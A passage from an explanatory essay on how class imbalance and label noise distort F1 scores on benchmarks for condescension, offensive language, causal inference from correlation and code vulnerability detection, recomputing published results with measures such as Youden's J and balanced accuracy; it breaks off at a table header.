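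For "in need", the published precision and recall imply that the model found 30 of 33 positives and wrongly flagged 22 of 193 negatives. For "immigrant", they imply that it found 2 of 7 positives and wrongly flagged 3 of 211 negatives. If positives had been as rare among the "in need" paragraphs as among the "immigrant" ones, the same error rates would have given an F1 of 0.34, almost the same as the "immigrant" score. The model may still be worse at finding condescension towards immigrants, since it missed five of the seven cases, but seven positives are too few to tell.

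### TalkDown's two versions

Wang and Potts (2019) built *TalkDown* from Reddit comments that another user had quoted and appeared to call condescending. Crowdworkers checked whether each reply really made that accusation, which gave 3,255 positives and about 1,740 negatives. Wang and Potts then added random comments as negatives to make a balanced version with 3,255 negatives and a skewed version with 65,100, or 20 for every positive. They chose this ratio from informal observation because nobody knew how common condescension was on Reddit.

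The paper's best model, a large version of BERT, had a macro-F1 of 0.654 on the balanced version and 0.684 on the skewed one. The macro-F1 of always giving the majority answer also rises, from 0.333 to 0.488, so the model's higher score doesn't show that the task is as easy when positives are rare.

Both baselines follow from the F1 formula. With equal classes, a constant answer has an F1 of 2/3 on the class it names and 0 on the other, for an average, or macro-F1, of 0.333. With 20 negatives per positive, always answering no has an F1 of 40/41, or 0.976, on the negatives and 0 on the positives, which raises the macro-F1 to 0.488. The macro-F1 of a coin flip, by contrast, falls from 0.50 to 0.371, because it scores 0.50 on each class in the balanced version but 0.656 on the negatives and 0.087 on the positives in the skewed one.

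Wang and Potts do not give F1 on the positives, but we can estimate it if we assume the model's error rates were the same on both versions. A recall of about 0.40 and a false-positive rate of about 0.03 reproduce both macro-F1 scores to within 0.003. F1 on the positives would then fall from 0.56 on the balanced version to 0.40 on the skewed one, while F1 on the negatives would rise from 0.75 to 0.97. Macro-F1 goes up because the rise is larger than the fall.

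The F1 on negatives rises so much because the model misses 60 per cent of the condescending comments, and each miss is a wrong "no". With equal classes, the model gives about 60 wrong noes for every 97 right ones, but with 20 negatives per positive it gives only about 3 for every 97. A model that rarely answers yes can therefore score higher on macro-F1 as positives become rarer, as models B and C did on the invented benchmark. Model A, which flagged far more comments, scored lower.

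The training data had a similar effect. Wang and Potts trained the same kind of model on the balanced data, on the skewed data, and on the skewed data with positives repeated to make them more common. The table shows three of these models, with rates estimated as above.

| Positives to negatives in training | Macro-F1, balanced | Macro-F1, skewed | Recall | False-positive rate | Positive F1, balanced | Positive F1, skewed |
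|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.708 | 0.542 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 3:20 | 0.654 | 0.684 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 1:20 | 0.574 | 0.670 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The model trained on equal classes has the highest scores on the balanced version and the lowest on the skewed one. It learned to answer yes far more readily, which produces many false positives when there are 20 negatives for every positive. It also had less than a tenth as much training data as the others, so the class mix may not explain the whole difference.

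These estimates assume that the two versions have similar negatives, which may not be true. If both versions include all the negatives that crowdworkers checked, those make up 53 per cent of the negatives in the balanced version but under 3 per cent in the skewed one. The checked negatives come from conversations in which someone used a word related to condescension and quoted the comment. The added negatives are random comments from exchanges that contain no such word, and they may be easier for a model to classify correctly. In that case, the model's false-positive rate would be lower on the skewed version, and some of the rise in macro-F1 would come from easier negatives. The good fit doesn't rule this out, because two unknown rates can usually be chosen to fit two scores.

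Some of the added negatives may also be condescending comments that nobody complained about. These would lower scores most on the skewed version, as untagged sarcasm does in the Reddit data.

### Offensive language in Danish

Adl Zarabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared a balanced version of one dataset with its natural mix. The full dataset has 3,289 Danish comments from Facebook and Reddit, of which 425, or 13 per cent, are offensive. For the balanced version, they kept all 425 and picked 425 of the non-offensive comments at random. They fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and tested each with eleven prompts, from a plain yes-or-no question to an instruction to judge as an expert moderator.

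The best F1 on the positive class was 0.84 on balanced data and 0.62 on the natural mix. Models trained on balanced data reached at most 0.70 on the natural mix. Adl Zarabi and colleagues conclude that class imbalance remains "a critical open challenge".

A drop of this size would occur even if the models were just as good at recognizing offensive comments. Take a model that classifies 84 per cent of each class correctly. Its F1 is 0.84 with equal classes, and at 13 per cent positives it is

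1.68 / (1.84 + 0.16 × 0.87/0.13) = 0.58.

Both scores on the natural mix are higher than this. The reverse comparison is also possible, using each model's precision and recall to estimate its F1 with equal classes. All five results in the table are for Google's Gemma 2, which had the best score in each setting.

| Training data | Test data | Prompt | Reported F1 | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 with equal classes |
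|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Balanced | Plain question | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Natural mix | Natural mix | Expert moderator | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Balanced | Natural mix | Type of speech act | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Natural mix | Natural mix | Plain question | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Balanced | Natural mix | Plain question | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

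With equal classes, the three best results would be between 0.77 and 0.84. The 0.84 measured on the balanced test set is the highest of 44 combinations of model and prompt, and it has a standard error of about 0.04 because the set has only 85 comments. There is little evidence that the best models did worse on the natural mix than the change in class balance alone would explain.

The results for the plain question are harder to explain. With balanced training data in both cases, Gemma's false-positive rate was 0.19 on the balanced test set and 0.66 on the natural mix. The non-offensive comments in both test sets came from the same corpus, and those in the balanced set were a random sample, so the class mix should not have changed the rate much. Adl Zarabi and colleagues ran a separate round of training and testing for each setting. They ran each experiment once, and the models' answers were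 partly random, so the results may vary a great deal from run to run. When they repeated the balanced experiment with less training data and a larger test set, Gemma's F1 on the plain question was 0.51 instead of 0.84.

The scores of 0.84 and 0.62 come from different training data, prompts and training runs as well as different class mixes, and the natural-mix training set was almost four times as large. The gap therefore can't be attributed to the class mix alone. Testing the same trained model with the same prompt on both versions, over several runs, would isolate the effect of the mix.

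Adl Zarabi and colleagues counted any output without a clear yes or no as a no, and these made up 21.5 per cent of outputs scored as negative. Under this rule, a failure to answer would be scored as correct about half the time on the balanced data and 87 per cent of the time on the natural mix. These correct answers do not raise F1, but a wrong yes would lower it.

The study also compared the language models with three smaller models from the BERT family. ScandiBERT, a model for Scandinavian languages, had the highest balanced F1 of the three, at 0.66, but the researchers point out that it labelled every comment offensive. DaBERT, a Danish model, scored 0.61. On the natural mix, DaBERT came first with 0.39, while ScandiBERT scored 0.23, the same as always answering yes.

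Always answering yes also gives a high F1 for the language models to beat on balanced data. Without fine-tuning, Mistral had an F1 of 0.68 with its best prompts, only 0.02 above ScandiBERT. But with one of those prompts it found 69 per cent of the offensive comments and wrongly flagged about a third of the others, for a Youden's J of roughly 0.35, compared with 0 for ScandiBERT.

Macro-F1 also complicates comparisons with earlier work on the Danish comments. Gemma's F1 of 0.70 is for the offensive comments alone, while the best system in the paper that introduced the data had a macro-F1 of 0.699. Adl Zarabi and colleagues break that score down into 0.921 on the non-offensive comments and 0.476 on the offensive ones. Gemma's 0.70 is a large improvement on 0.476, although the two systems had different test sets.

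Even the natural share of positives, 13 per cent, is probably higher than a moderator would face. The annotators counted any profanity as offensive, and the corpus's creators had found some of the comments by searching for offensive terms. Adl Zarabi and colleagues cite an estimate that 2 to 3 per cent of Twitter posts on a typical day are hateful. The Gemma model with an F1 of 0.70 would score 0.38 if 2.5 per cent of comments were positive and its error rates stayed the same.

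## Inferring causation from correlation

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Corr2Cause, a benchmark that tests whether language models can work out causes from correlations alone, without knowing anything about the subject. A formal rule determines every right answer, whereas sarcasm and condescension benchmarks depend on labels that people can get wrong.

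Each item has a premise and a hypothesis. One premise describes a closed system of three variables in which A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. The hypothesis is that A directly causes C, and the right answer is yes. If C caused both A and B, or if A affected B through C, then A and B would be correlated. The only arrangement left is that A and B both cause C. (This assumes that there are no hidden variables and that no two effects happen to cancel out.)

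Now suppose that A and B do correlate, but become independent once C is held fixed. Three causal arrangements fit this premise: A causes C, which causes B; B causes C, which causes A; or C causes both. A causes C in only one of them, so the hypothesis that A causes C could be true but doesn't follow from the premise, and the answer is no.

### Why most answers are no

Jin and colleagues used a program to list the possible causal graphs for two to six variables and group those that imply the same correlations. The program then generated six hypotheses for each pair of variables. Four are that one variable causes the other, either directly or only indirectly, with each variable taken in turn as the cause. The other two are that the variables have a common cause and that they have a common effect. A hypothesis counts as valid only if it is true in every graph in the group.

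Most hypotheses fail this test. At most one of the first four can be true of any pair, even when the whole graph is known. A group also contains 2.66 graphs on average, and a hypothesis is invalid if it is false in any one of them.

In the full dataset, 18.57 per cent of hypotheses are valid. The share rises from zero with two variables to 18.85 per cent with six. The share is lower in the test set because small graphs are more common there. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, report that 342 of the 2,246 test hypotheses are valid, or 15.23 per cent. Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025), in *Structured Thinking Matters*, put the share at about 20 per cent.

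The baseline of always answering yes has an F1 of 0.264 at the exact share and 0.333 at the rounded 20 per cent. The best untuned model of 2023 scored 0.334, so anyone who used the rounded figure would conclude that the model had only matched always answering yes.

### Seventeen models and a constant answer

Jin and colleagues tested seventeen models without training them on the task. Six were small models already trained on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The other eleven, including GPT-4, were general-purpose models that had to answer only "Yes" or "No". The table ranks all seventeen by F1 and adds Youden's J, calculated from the published figures.

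| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART MNLI | 0.334 | 0.316 | 0.354 | 0.785 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.291 | 0.209 | 0.477 | 0.646 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 0.278 | 0.166 | 0.865 | 0.316 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 0.274 | 0.160 | 0.980 | 0.211 | 0.05 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.274 | 0.159 | 0.974 | 0.213 | 0.05 |
| LLaMa-7B | 0.268 | 0.155 | 0.994 | 0.174 | 0.02 |
| DistilBART MNLI | 0.267 | 0.159 | 0.836 | 0.302 | 0.04 |
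| **Always yes** (same as GPT-3 Curie) | 0.264 | 0.152 | 1 | 0.152 | 0 |
| **Coin flip** | 0.233 | 0.152 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| RoBERTa MNLI | 0.228 | 0.347 | 0.170 | 0.825 | 0.11 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.219 | 0.135 | 0.582 | 0.367 | −0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.217 | 0.178 | 0.278 | 0.695 | 0.05 |
| DistilBERT MNLI | 0.207 | 0.241 | 0.181 | 0.789 | 0.08 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.180 | 0.118 | 0.374 | 0.480 | −0.13 |
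| text-davinci-003 | 0.157 | 0.134 | 0.190 | 0.690 | −0.03 |
| DeBERTa MNLI | 0.145 | 0.147 | 0.143 | 0.743 | −0.01 |
| BERT MNLI | 0.028 | 0.072 | 0.018 | 0.816 | −0.02 |
| **Always no** (same as GPT-3 Ada) | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0.848 | 0 |

Jin and colleagues concluded that many models were "worse than random guess". The best model, BART, had an F1 of 33.38 out of 100, and their random baseline had 20.4. They describe the baseline as choosing each answer half the time, but its published precision and recall imply that it answered yes to only 32 per cent of items. A real coin flip would average 23.3. Five models score below the published baseline and nine below the coin flip.

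Some of these models did better than random at the task. RoBERTa answered yes to only 167 of the 2,246 items, and 58 of those answers were right. It was three times as likely to accept a valid hypothesis as an invalid one. Random guessing with the same share of yes answers would give an F1 of about 0.10, less than half of RoBERTa's 0.228. LLaMa-7B could barely tell valid hypotheses from invalid ones, but it has a higher F1, 0.268, because it answered yes to 98 per cent of items.

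By contrast, text-davinci-001 really was worse than random, accepting 37 per cent of the valid hypotheses and 50 per cent of the invalid ones. That gap is too large to be due to chance, even though about half the items in this version of the test set repeat others in different words or with the variables swapped.

### Answers that depend on the type of question

A positive J doesn't show that a model can reason about causes either, because some types of hypothesis are valid much more often than others. The published results by type imply that 121 of the 373 common-effect hypotheses (32 per cent) are valid, compared with 12 per cent of the rest. A common effect of two otherwise unconnected variables produces a recognizable pattern of correlations, as in the first example above, so every graph in the group includes that common effect.

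Answering yes to every common-effect hypothesis and no to everything else would give an F1 of 0.338 and a J of 0.22, narrowly beating all seventeen models without reading the premise. BART may have done nearly this. It had 121 hits and 262 false alarms, which is what a model would get by accepting all 373 common-effect hypotheses and ten invalid ones of other types. Jin and colleagues don't break down BART's answers by type, so this is only a guess.

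GPT-4 answered no to all 750 hypotheses about direct causes and yes to 87 per cent of those about common causes or common effects. Among the common-effect hypotheses, it answered yes to 82 per cent of the valid ones and 91 per cent of the invalid ones. It did better on indirect causes, answering yes to 44 per cent of the valid hypotheses and 15 per cent of the invalid ones.

The low scores in 2023 therefore reflected weak ability, at least when models had to answer without showing their work. However, F1 was a poor guide to which models had some ability, and most comparisons with random guessing depended on how often a model answered yes. Balancing the classes would not have removed the shortcut unless each type of hypothesis also had equal numbers of valid and invalid items.

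### Fine-tuning and reworded questions

Jin and colleagues then trained models on the benchmark's training items. The best model, a large version of RoBERTa, reached an F1 of 94.74, with a precision of 92.24, a recall of 97.37 and an accuracy of 98.35. To find out whether it had learned to reason, they changed the test items without changing the right answers. In one test they reworded the hypotheses, for example from "directly causes" to "directly affects", and in another they renamed the variables, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X.

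RoBERTa's F1 fell to 55.45 on the reworded items and 67.87 on the items with renamed variables. Every other fine-tuned model also got much worse, and one fell from 94.29 to 31.99 on the renamed items. The share of valid hypotheses was the same in all these tests, so class balance can't explain the drops.

Most of RoBERTa's new errors on the renamed items were missed positives. The results by type imply that it missed 135 valid hypotheses, up from 9, while its false alarms rose from 28 to 61. A different cut-off might have recovered some of the loss. But J also fell, from 0.96 to 0.57, so the model was worse at telling valid from invalid hypotheses at the cut-off it used. Its accuracy was still 91 per cent, which makes the decline look much smaller than the fall in F1 does, but always answering no would get 85 per cent.

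The model could learn to predict whether a hypothesis was valid from its wording, without learning to infer causation. Jin and colleagues found that phrases such as "a cause for" and "A causes something" appeared mainly in invalid hypotheses. These phrases come from the templates for indirect causes, and only about 8 per cent of the indirect-cause hypotheses in the test set are valid.

### Better prompts and reasoning models

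A model's F1 can also rise because it answers yes more often. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a prompt with two worked examples and an instruction to think step by step, its F1 rose from 21.69 to 25.44. Recall rose from 28 to 48 per cent, but precision fell slightly, from 17.8 to 17.3 per cent, and accuracy fell from 69 to 52 per cent. The new prompt seems to have produced more yes answers without making them more reliable, and the F1 was still lower than always answering yes would have given.

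Sgouritsa and colleagues had more success by splitting the task into eight questions that follow the PC algorithm, a standard procedure for finding causes from correlations. The algorithm connects every pair of variables, removes the connections that the independence statements rule out, and then works out as many causal directions as it can. Google's PaLM 2 reached an F1 of 0.64 and an accuracy of 88.7 per cent with this method, compared with an F1 of 0.30 with ordinary step-by-step examples. Given the known share of positives, those scores imply a recall of about 0.66 and a false-positive rate of about 0.07, so the improvement was real. Renaming the variables in the prompts did not lower PaLM 2's score, and rewording the prompts lowered it only slightly.

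The paper also reports accuracy close to 100 per cent on items with two to four variables and a drop with five or six. Some of that pattern comes from the class balance. The right answer is no for every two-variable and four-variable item in the test set, so accuracy on those items shows only that the model can answer no.

Two studies from 2025 used a newer test set of 1,162 items, from which Jin and colleagues had removed the duplicates. About 180 of its hypotheses (15.5 per cent) are valid, judging by the published scores. Sun and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, either to answer directly or to draw up a graph of the correlations first. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They put the whole PC algorithm into one prompt or split it across four. Neither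 study used a balanced version of the test set, so the last column gives estimates of F1 with equal classes, calculated from each system's error rates.

| System | F1 | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | False-positive rate | F1 with equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0.27 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B, direct answer | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-32B, graph first | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
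| DeepSeek-R1-70B, one prompt | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| OpenAI o3-mini, one prompt | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| OpenAI o3-mini, four prompts | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.87 |

Drawing the graph first raised Qwen's J from 0.20 to 0.46 but barely changed its accuracy. Qwen correctly identified 57 more valid hypotheses but wrongly accepted 59 more invalid ones, so the two changes almost cancelled out in accuracy. J rose because the test set has more than five times as many invalid hypotheses as valid ones, which makes the 57 a much larger share of their class than the 59.

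The ranking of the two strongest models depends on the class mix. OpenAI's o3-mini has a higher F1 than DeepSeek-R1 with either prompting method, but R1 would score higher with equal classes because it finds more of the valid hypotheses. The smaller DeepSeek-R1-70B is 18 points behind o3-mini with one prompt, yet its estimated F1 with equal classes is slightly higher. Its J is 0.54 and o3-mini's is 0.58, so the two are about equally good at telling valid from invalid hypotheses. Most of the 18-point gap comes from the smaller model answering yes more often.

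These results show that the task is not too hard for all language models. It is less clear how much of the improvement since 2023 comes from the models, because even the single prompt named the main steps of the PC algorithm. Given a question much like the original one, Qwen3-32B did no better than BART when it answered directly. Much stronger models have come out since these tests, so 0.84 is probably not the limit.

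### CausalT5k and its two rates

More recent causal benchmarks report rates or scores that make it easier to spot a model's reluctance to say yes. *CausalT5K* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,147 short cases from fields such as medicine, economics and history. In the simplest part, a model has to accept claims backed by a sound design, such as a randomized trial, and reject claims based on errors such as mistaking an effect for a cause. The researchers report Utility, the share of sound claims accepted (recall), and Safety, the share of unsound claims rejected (one minus the false-positive rate).

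Geng and colleagues tested five models on a balanced set of 100 cases. They point out that a model that rejected every claim would score 50 per cent, which looks mediocre rather than broken. Reporting accuracy separately for true and false claims would reveal the problem, because the model would score 0 per cent on the true claims and 100 per cent on the false ones.

| Model | Sound claims accepted | Unsound claims rejected | Accuracy |
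|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 40% | 96% | 68% |

Claude Haiku 3.5 accepted 20 of the 50 sound claims and only 2 of the 50 unsound ones, a pattern Geng and colleagues call the Skepticism Trap. Its F1 would be 0.56, below the 0.67 for accepting every claim, even though it accepted sound claims ten times as often as unsound ones. With only 50 claims of each kind, small differences between models mean little, but the gap between Haiku's 40% acceptance of sound claims and its 96% rejection of unsound ones is too large to be chance.

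One of Haiku's errors suggests that it was using a stricter definition of a cause than the benchmark does. In the example, someone strikes a match, friction creates heat and the sulphur ignites. Haiku rejected the claim that striking the match caused it to light, calling it "an oversimplification" because oxygen and other conditions were also necessary. That answer is wrong by the benchmark's test, which is whether the match would have lit without the strike, but it doesn't show that Haiku failed to understand what lit the match.

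Another part of CausalT5k consists of 1,360 cases in which a correlation makes a causal claim tempting but the right answer is always no. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was right 98.5 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 82.7 per cent. Geng and colleagues treat the errors as failures to distinguish correlation from causation. But a model that rejected every claim would score 100 per cent, so the results can't separate good causal reasoning from a habit of saying no, which is the problem the two rates were meant to solve. Separating them would require the same models' answers to a similar set of valid claims.

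### CLEAR-3K and the correlation coefficient

*CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) has 3,008 questions taken from school materials. Each gives an assertion and a reason, and a model must say whether the reason explains the assertion. For example, one question gives the assertion that the cerebellum coordinates movement and the reason that the medulla controls coughing and sneezing. Both statements are true, but the reason doesn't explain the assertion, so the answer is no. The answer is also no if either statement is false.

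The right answer is yes for 39 per cent of the questions, so always answering yes would give an F1 of 0.56. Liu and colleagues report MCC instead of F1 because it counts correct rejections. They also give separate acceptance and rejection rates for the 1,895 questions in which both statements are true.

| Model | Real explanations accepted | Non-explanations rejected | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 12% | 87% | −0.01 |
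| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 85% | 64% | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 93% | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 87% | 66% | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 80% | 76% | 0.55 |

The small Llama model rejects most explanations, as Claude Haiku 3.5 does with causal claims, but it shows no ability to distinguish real explanations from the others, accepting 12 per cent of the real ones and 13 per cent of the rest. The two Qwen models have the same MCC, but the older one accepts about ten percentage points more of the non-explanations. This difference would matter when checking a collection with few real explanations.

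Liu and colleagues conclude that models accept explanations too readily as they grow. This fits the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose smallest models answer no to most pairs. It doesn't fit Qwen 3. Its 14-billion-parameter model accepts about as many real explanations as the 1.7-billion one, but rejects 76 per cent of the non-explanations, compared with 65 per cent for the smaller model. Gemma's smallest model already accepts 64 per cent of the non-explanations.

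The paper also reports that MCC levels off at 0.55, but this applies only to the questions in which both statements are true. On all 3,008 questions, the best models reach 0.66. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3, nearly all of the difference comes from easier negatives, since it rejects 94 per cent of pairs that contain a false statement. The change in class mix has almost no effect on its MCC, because in both sets the model answers yes about as often as yes is correct.

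## Vulnerable code in rare and in equal numbers

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, for example to crash a program or read private data. Benchmarks of vulnerability detection usually show a model one function, a named block of code that does a particular job, and ask whether it is vulnerable. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on the subject from leading conferences and journals and found that 88 per cent used this format. In some of these benchmarks nearly half the functions are vulnerable, and in others only a few per cent are.

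### Labels from security fixes

Developers save each change to a program as a commit. To build a dataset, researchers collect commits that fixed known vulnerabilities. They label the old version of every changed function as vulnerable, and the repaired versions and unchanged functions as safe. This takes so little work that they can label hundreds of thousands of functions, but many of the labels are wrong, because security fixes often change functions that had nothing wrong with them. For example, if developers fix an overflow by passing a function the size of its memory buffer, they must also edit every function that calls it, and researchers then label all of those callers as vulnerable.

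Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) built PrimeVul, a dataset with stricter rules, in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. A function counts as vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function, or if the US government's vulnerability database points to that function. They also removed duplicates and set aside the most recent tenth of the data for testing.

The table compares PrimeVul with three older datasets. Both teams hand-checked samples of functions labelled vulnerable, although Ding and colleagues took their figures for BigVul and DiverseVul from an earlier study.

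| Dataset | Share labelled vulnerable | F1 of always yes | Correct "vulnerable" labels, Ding and colleagues | Correct "vulnerable" labels, Risse and colleagues | Vulnerable test functions also in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 24% | 47% | 0.6% |
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 25% | 39% | 12.7% |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 60% | 65% | 3.3% |
| PrimeVul | 3.0% | 0.06 | 86% to 92% | not checked | 0% |

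As in the Reddit data, wrong labels limit how well a good detector can score. Suppose a model flags exactly the functions that are vulnerable. If only 25 per cent of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels are right, the model's recall would be 0.25 and its F1 0.40. At 39 per cent, its F1 would be 0.56. Published systems have scored as high as 0.96 on BigVul, so they must be predicting something other than vulnerability that correlates with the label, perhaps the kind of function developers tend to edit during a security fix.

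### A fall in F1 from 68 to 3

Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on BigVul. Its F1 was 68.26 out of 100 on BigVul's test set and 3.09 on PrimeVul's. The result is dated, since much stronger models have come out, but it shows that a single comparison of F1 scores can reflect many differences at once.

The class mix explains little of the fall. If 4.5 per cent of BigVul's test functions are vulnerable, StarCoder2's published accuracy and F1 imply a recall of 0.91 and a false-positive rate of 0.035. In PrimeVul's test set, 695 of 25,911 functions, or 2.7 per cent, are vulnerable. With the same error rates, StarCoder2 would have an F1 of about 0.57 on PrimeVul.

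The PrimeVul scores imply that StarCoder2's recall collapsed to 0.02, with only 83 functions flagged, 12 of them vulnerable. Its F1 was lower than the 0.05 for always answering yes, although 83 functions chosen at random would have included only about two vulnerable ones. Balancing the test set would hardly have helped, since the same error rates give an F1 of 0.03 with equal classes.

A model that rarely answers yes might still rank functions well. Ding and colleagues therefore also set each model's cut-off so that the model wrongly flagged at most 0.5 per cent of safe functions, and measured how many vulnerable ones it missed. The table's last column gives the share of vulnerable functions each model found, which does not depend on prevalence or on the model's usual cut-off.

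| StarCoder2 trained on | Tested on | F1 | Vulnerable functions found at a 0.5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 0.68 | 31% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 0.03 | 3% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 0.18 | 10% |

Exact duplicates could account for part of the fall from 31 to 3 per cent. If StarCoder2 found every copied function in BigVul's test set, it found about 21 per cent of the others, so the copies added at most ten points. Near-copies may have added more, because BigVul's random split can put functions that one commit repaired in the same way into both the training and the test data.

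Training data accounts for the difference between 3 and 10 per cent, because the test set was the same in both cases. The rest of the gap could come from stricter labels, later code or a different set of projects. Ding and colleagues did not change these one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

They tested whether the skewed training data was to blame, using UniXcoder, a much smaller model of code. Giving more weight to errors on vulnerable functions during training raised its F1 from 0.21 to 0.24 in one setting, but at the strict cut-off it still missed about 90 per cent of vulnerable functions. They concluded that class imbalance was not the main problem. That is reasonable for the training data, but they used the same test set throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how the test set's class balance affects F1.

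Ding and colleagues prefer the strict cut-off to F1 because developers stop reading warnings if too many are false. The two measures can rank models differently. On BigVul, UniXcoder had a slightly lower F1 than StarCoder2 but found 38 per cent of the vulnerable functions at the strict cut-off, compared with StarCoder2's 31 per cent. When nearly all code is safe, even a 0.5 per cent false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than hits. On PrimeVul, that rate gives about 126 false alarms, while the best StarCoder2 result in the table corresponds to 72 hits.

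### Word counts and missing context

Risse and colleagues tested how well a model could do without understanding code. They trained a simple classifier on how often each word appeared in a function, ignoring word order. The table compares its F1 with the best published result they found for each dataset.

| Dataset | Always yes | Word counts | Best published system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
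| BigVul | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| DiverseVul | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

The BigVul result is the most damaging because word counts scored about ten times as high as a constant answer, and higher than StarCoder2 did in the other study. The similar score on Devign, 0.62, means much less because always answering yes would score 0.65 if the evaluation data has the same class balance as the whole dataset. The classifier still learned something from Devign, since its accuracy was 63 per cent and a constant answer would get at most 52. Word counts were of little use on DiverseVul.

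This shows that a high F1 on BigVul is possible without following what the code does. As Risse and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that the published systems relied on word frequencies.

Their other objection is that a function's code alone often doesn't show whether it is vulnerable. One function in DiverseVul divides by a number that another part of the program supplies. If that number is zero, the program crashes, but the function doesn't show whether any caller can pass a zero. Risse and colleagues examined 300 functions labelled vulnerable and confirmed that 151 were. All 151 were vulnerable only because of something outside the function, most often the arguments it received or the behaviour of another function it called. They also examined 90 functions labelled safe and were able to invent plausible contexts that would make 82 of them vulnerable.

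They conclude that nobody can soundly evaluate vulnerability detection one function at a time. That may be too strong. A model can't be certain whether a missing check matters, but it can still learn that functions without such checks are more often vulnerable, and a benchmark can measure whether its guesses beat chance. The finding does mean that no honest method is likely to get a perfect score, and that scores on isolated functions are poor evidence of how well newer systems that can read the rest of the program perform.

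### A test set with 2.5 per cent positives

Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, collected functions from security fixes made between October 2023 and October 2024, so that most of the models they tested could not have seen them in training. The set has 646 vulnerable functions and 24,890 others, a prevalence of 2.5 per cent.

CodeLlama-13B, an open model from Meta, answered yes for every function and had an F1 of 4.93 out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini scored only slightly higher, at 7.22, although it had some ability to tell the classes apart: it flagged 74 per cent of the vulnerable functions and 49 per cent of the others. The table's last column shows what each system would score if its error rates stayed the same and the classes were equal in size. The two fine-tuned models were trained on equal numbers of vulnerable and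 safe functions.

| System | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 with equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B (always yes) | 0.049 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o Mini, prompted | 0.072 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, prompted | 0.076 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, fine-tuned | 0.120 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| PDBERT, fine-tuned | 0.142 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

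With equal classes, GPT-4o Mini would score 0.66, just below the score for always answering yes. Its modest ability doesn't show in F1 with either class mix. When 2.5 per cent of functions are vulnerable, it raises about 25 false alarms for each vulnerable function it finds, which keeps its F1 low. With equal classes, always answering yes scores so high that missing a quarter of the vulnerable functions cancels out the model's gain from clearing half the safe ones.

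Balanced accuracy separates the systems better. On this test set, GPT-4o Mini scores slightly higher than the prompted DeepSeek-Coder on balanced accuracy but slightly lower on F1. These small gaps mean little, because Li and colleagues tried eight kinds of prompt on each model and reported the best test result. On a later part of the data, they found that GPT-5 Mini did better than GPT-4o Mini but worse than most of the fine-tuned models.

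### PDBERT with skewed and balanced training

PDBERT is a small model, with 125 million parameters, trained to predict how the parts of a program depend on one another. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on data with 33 safe functions for every vulnerable one, and another on equal numbers of each. They then tested both copies on PrimeVul functions, 3.0 per cent of which were vulnerable.

| PDBERT's training data | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Vulnerable functions found (of 694) | False alarms (of 22,450) |
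|---|---|---|---|---|
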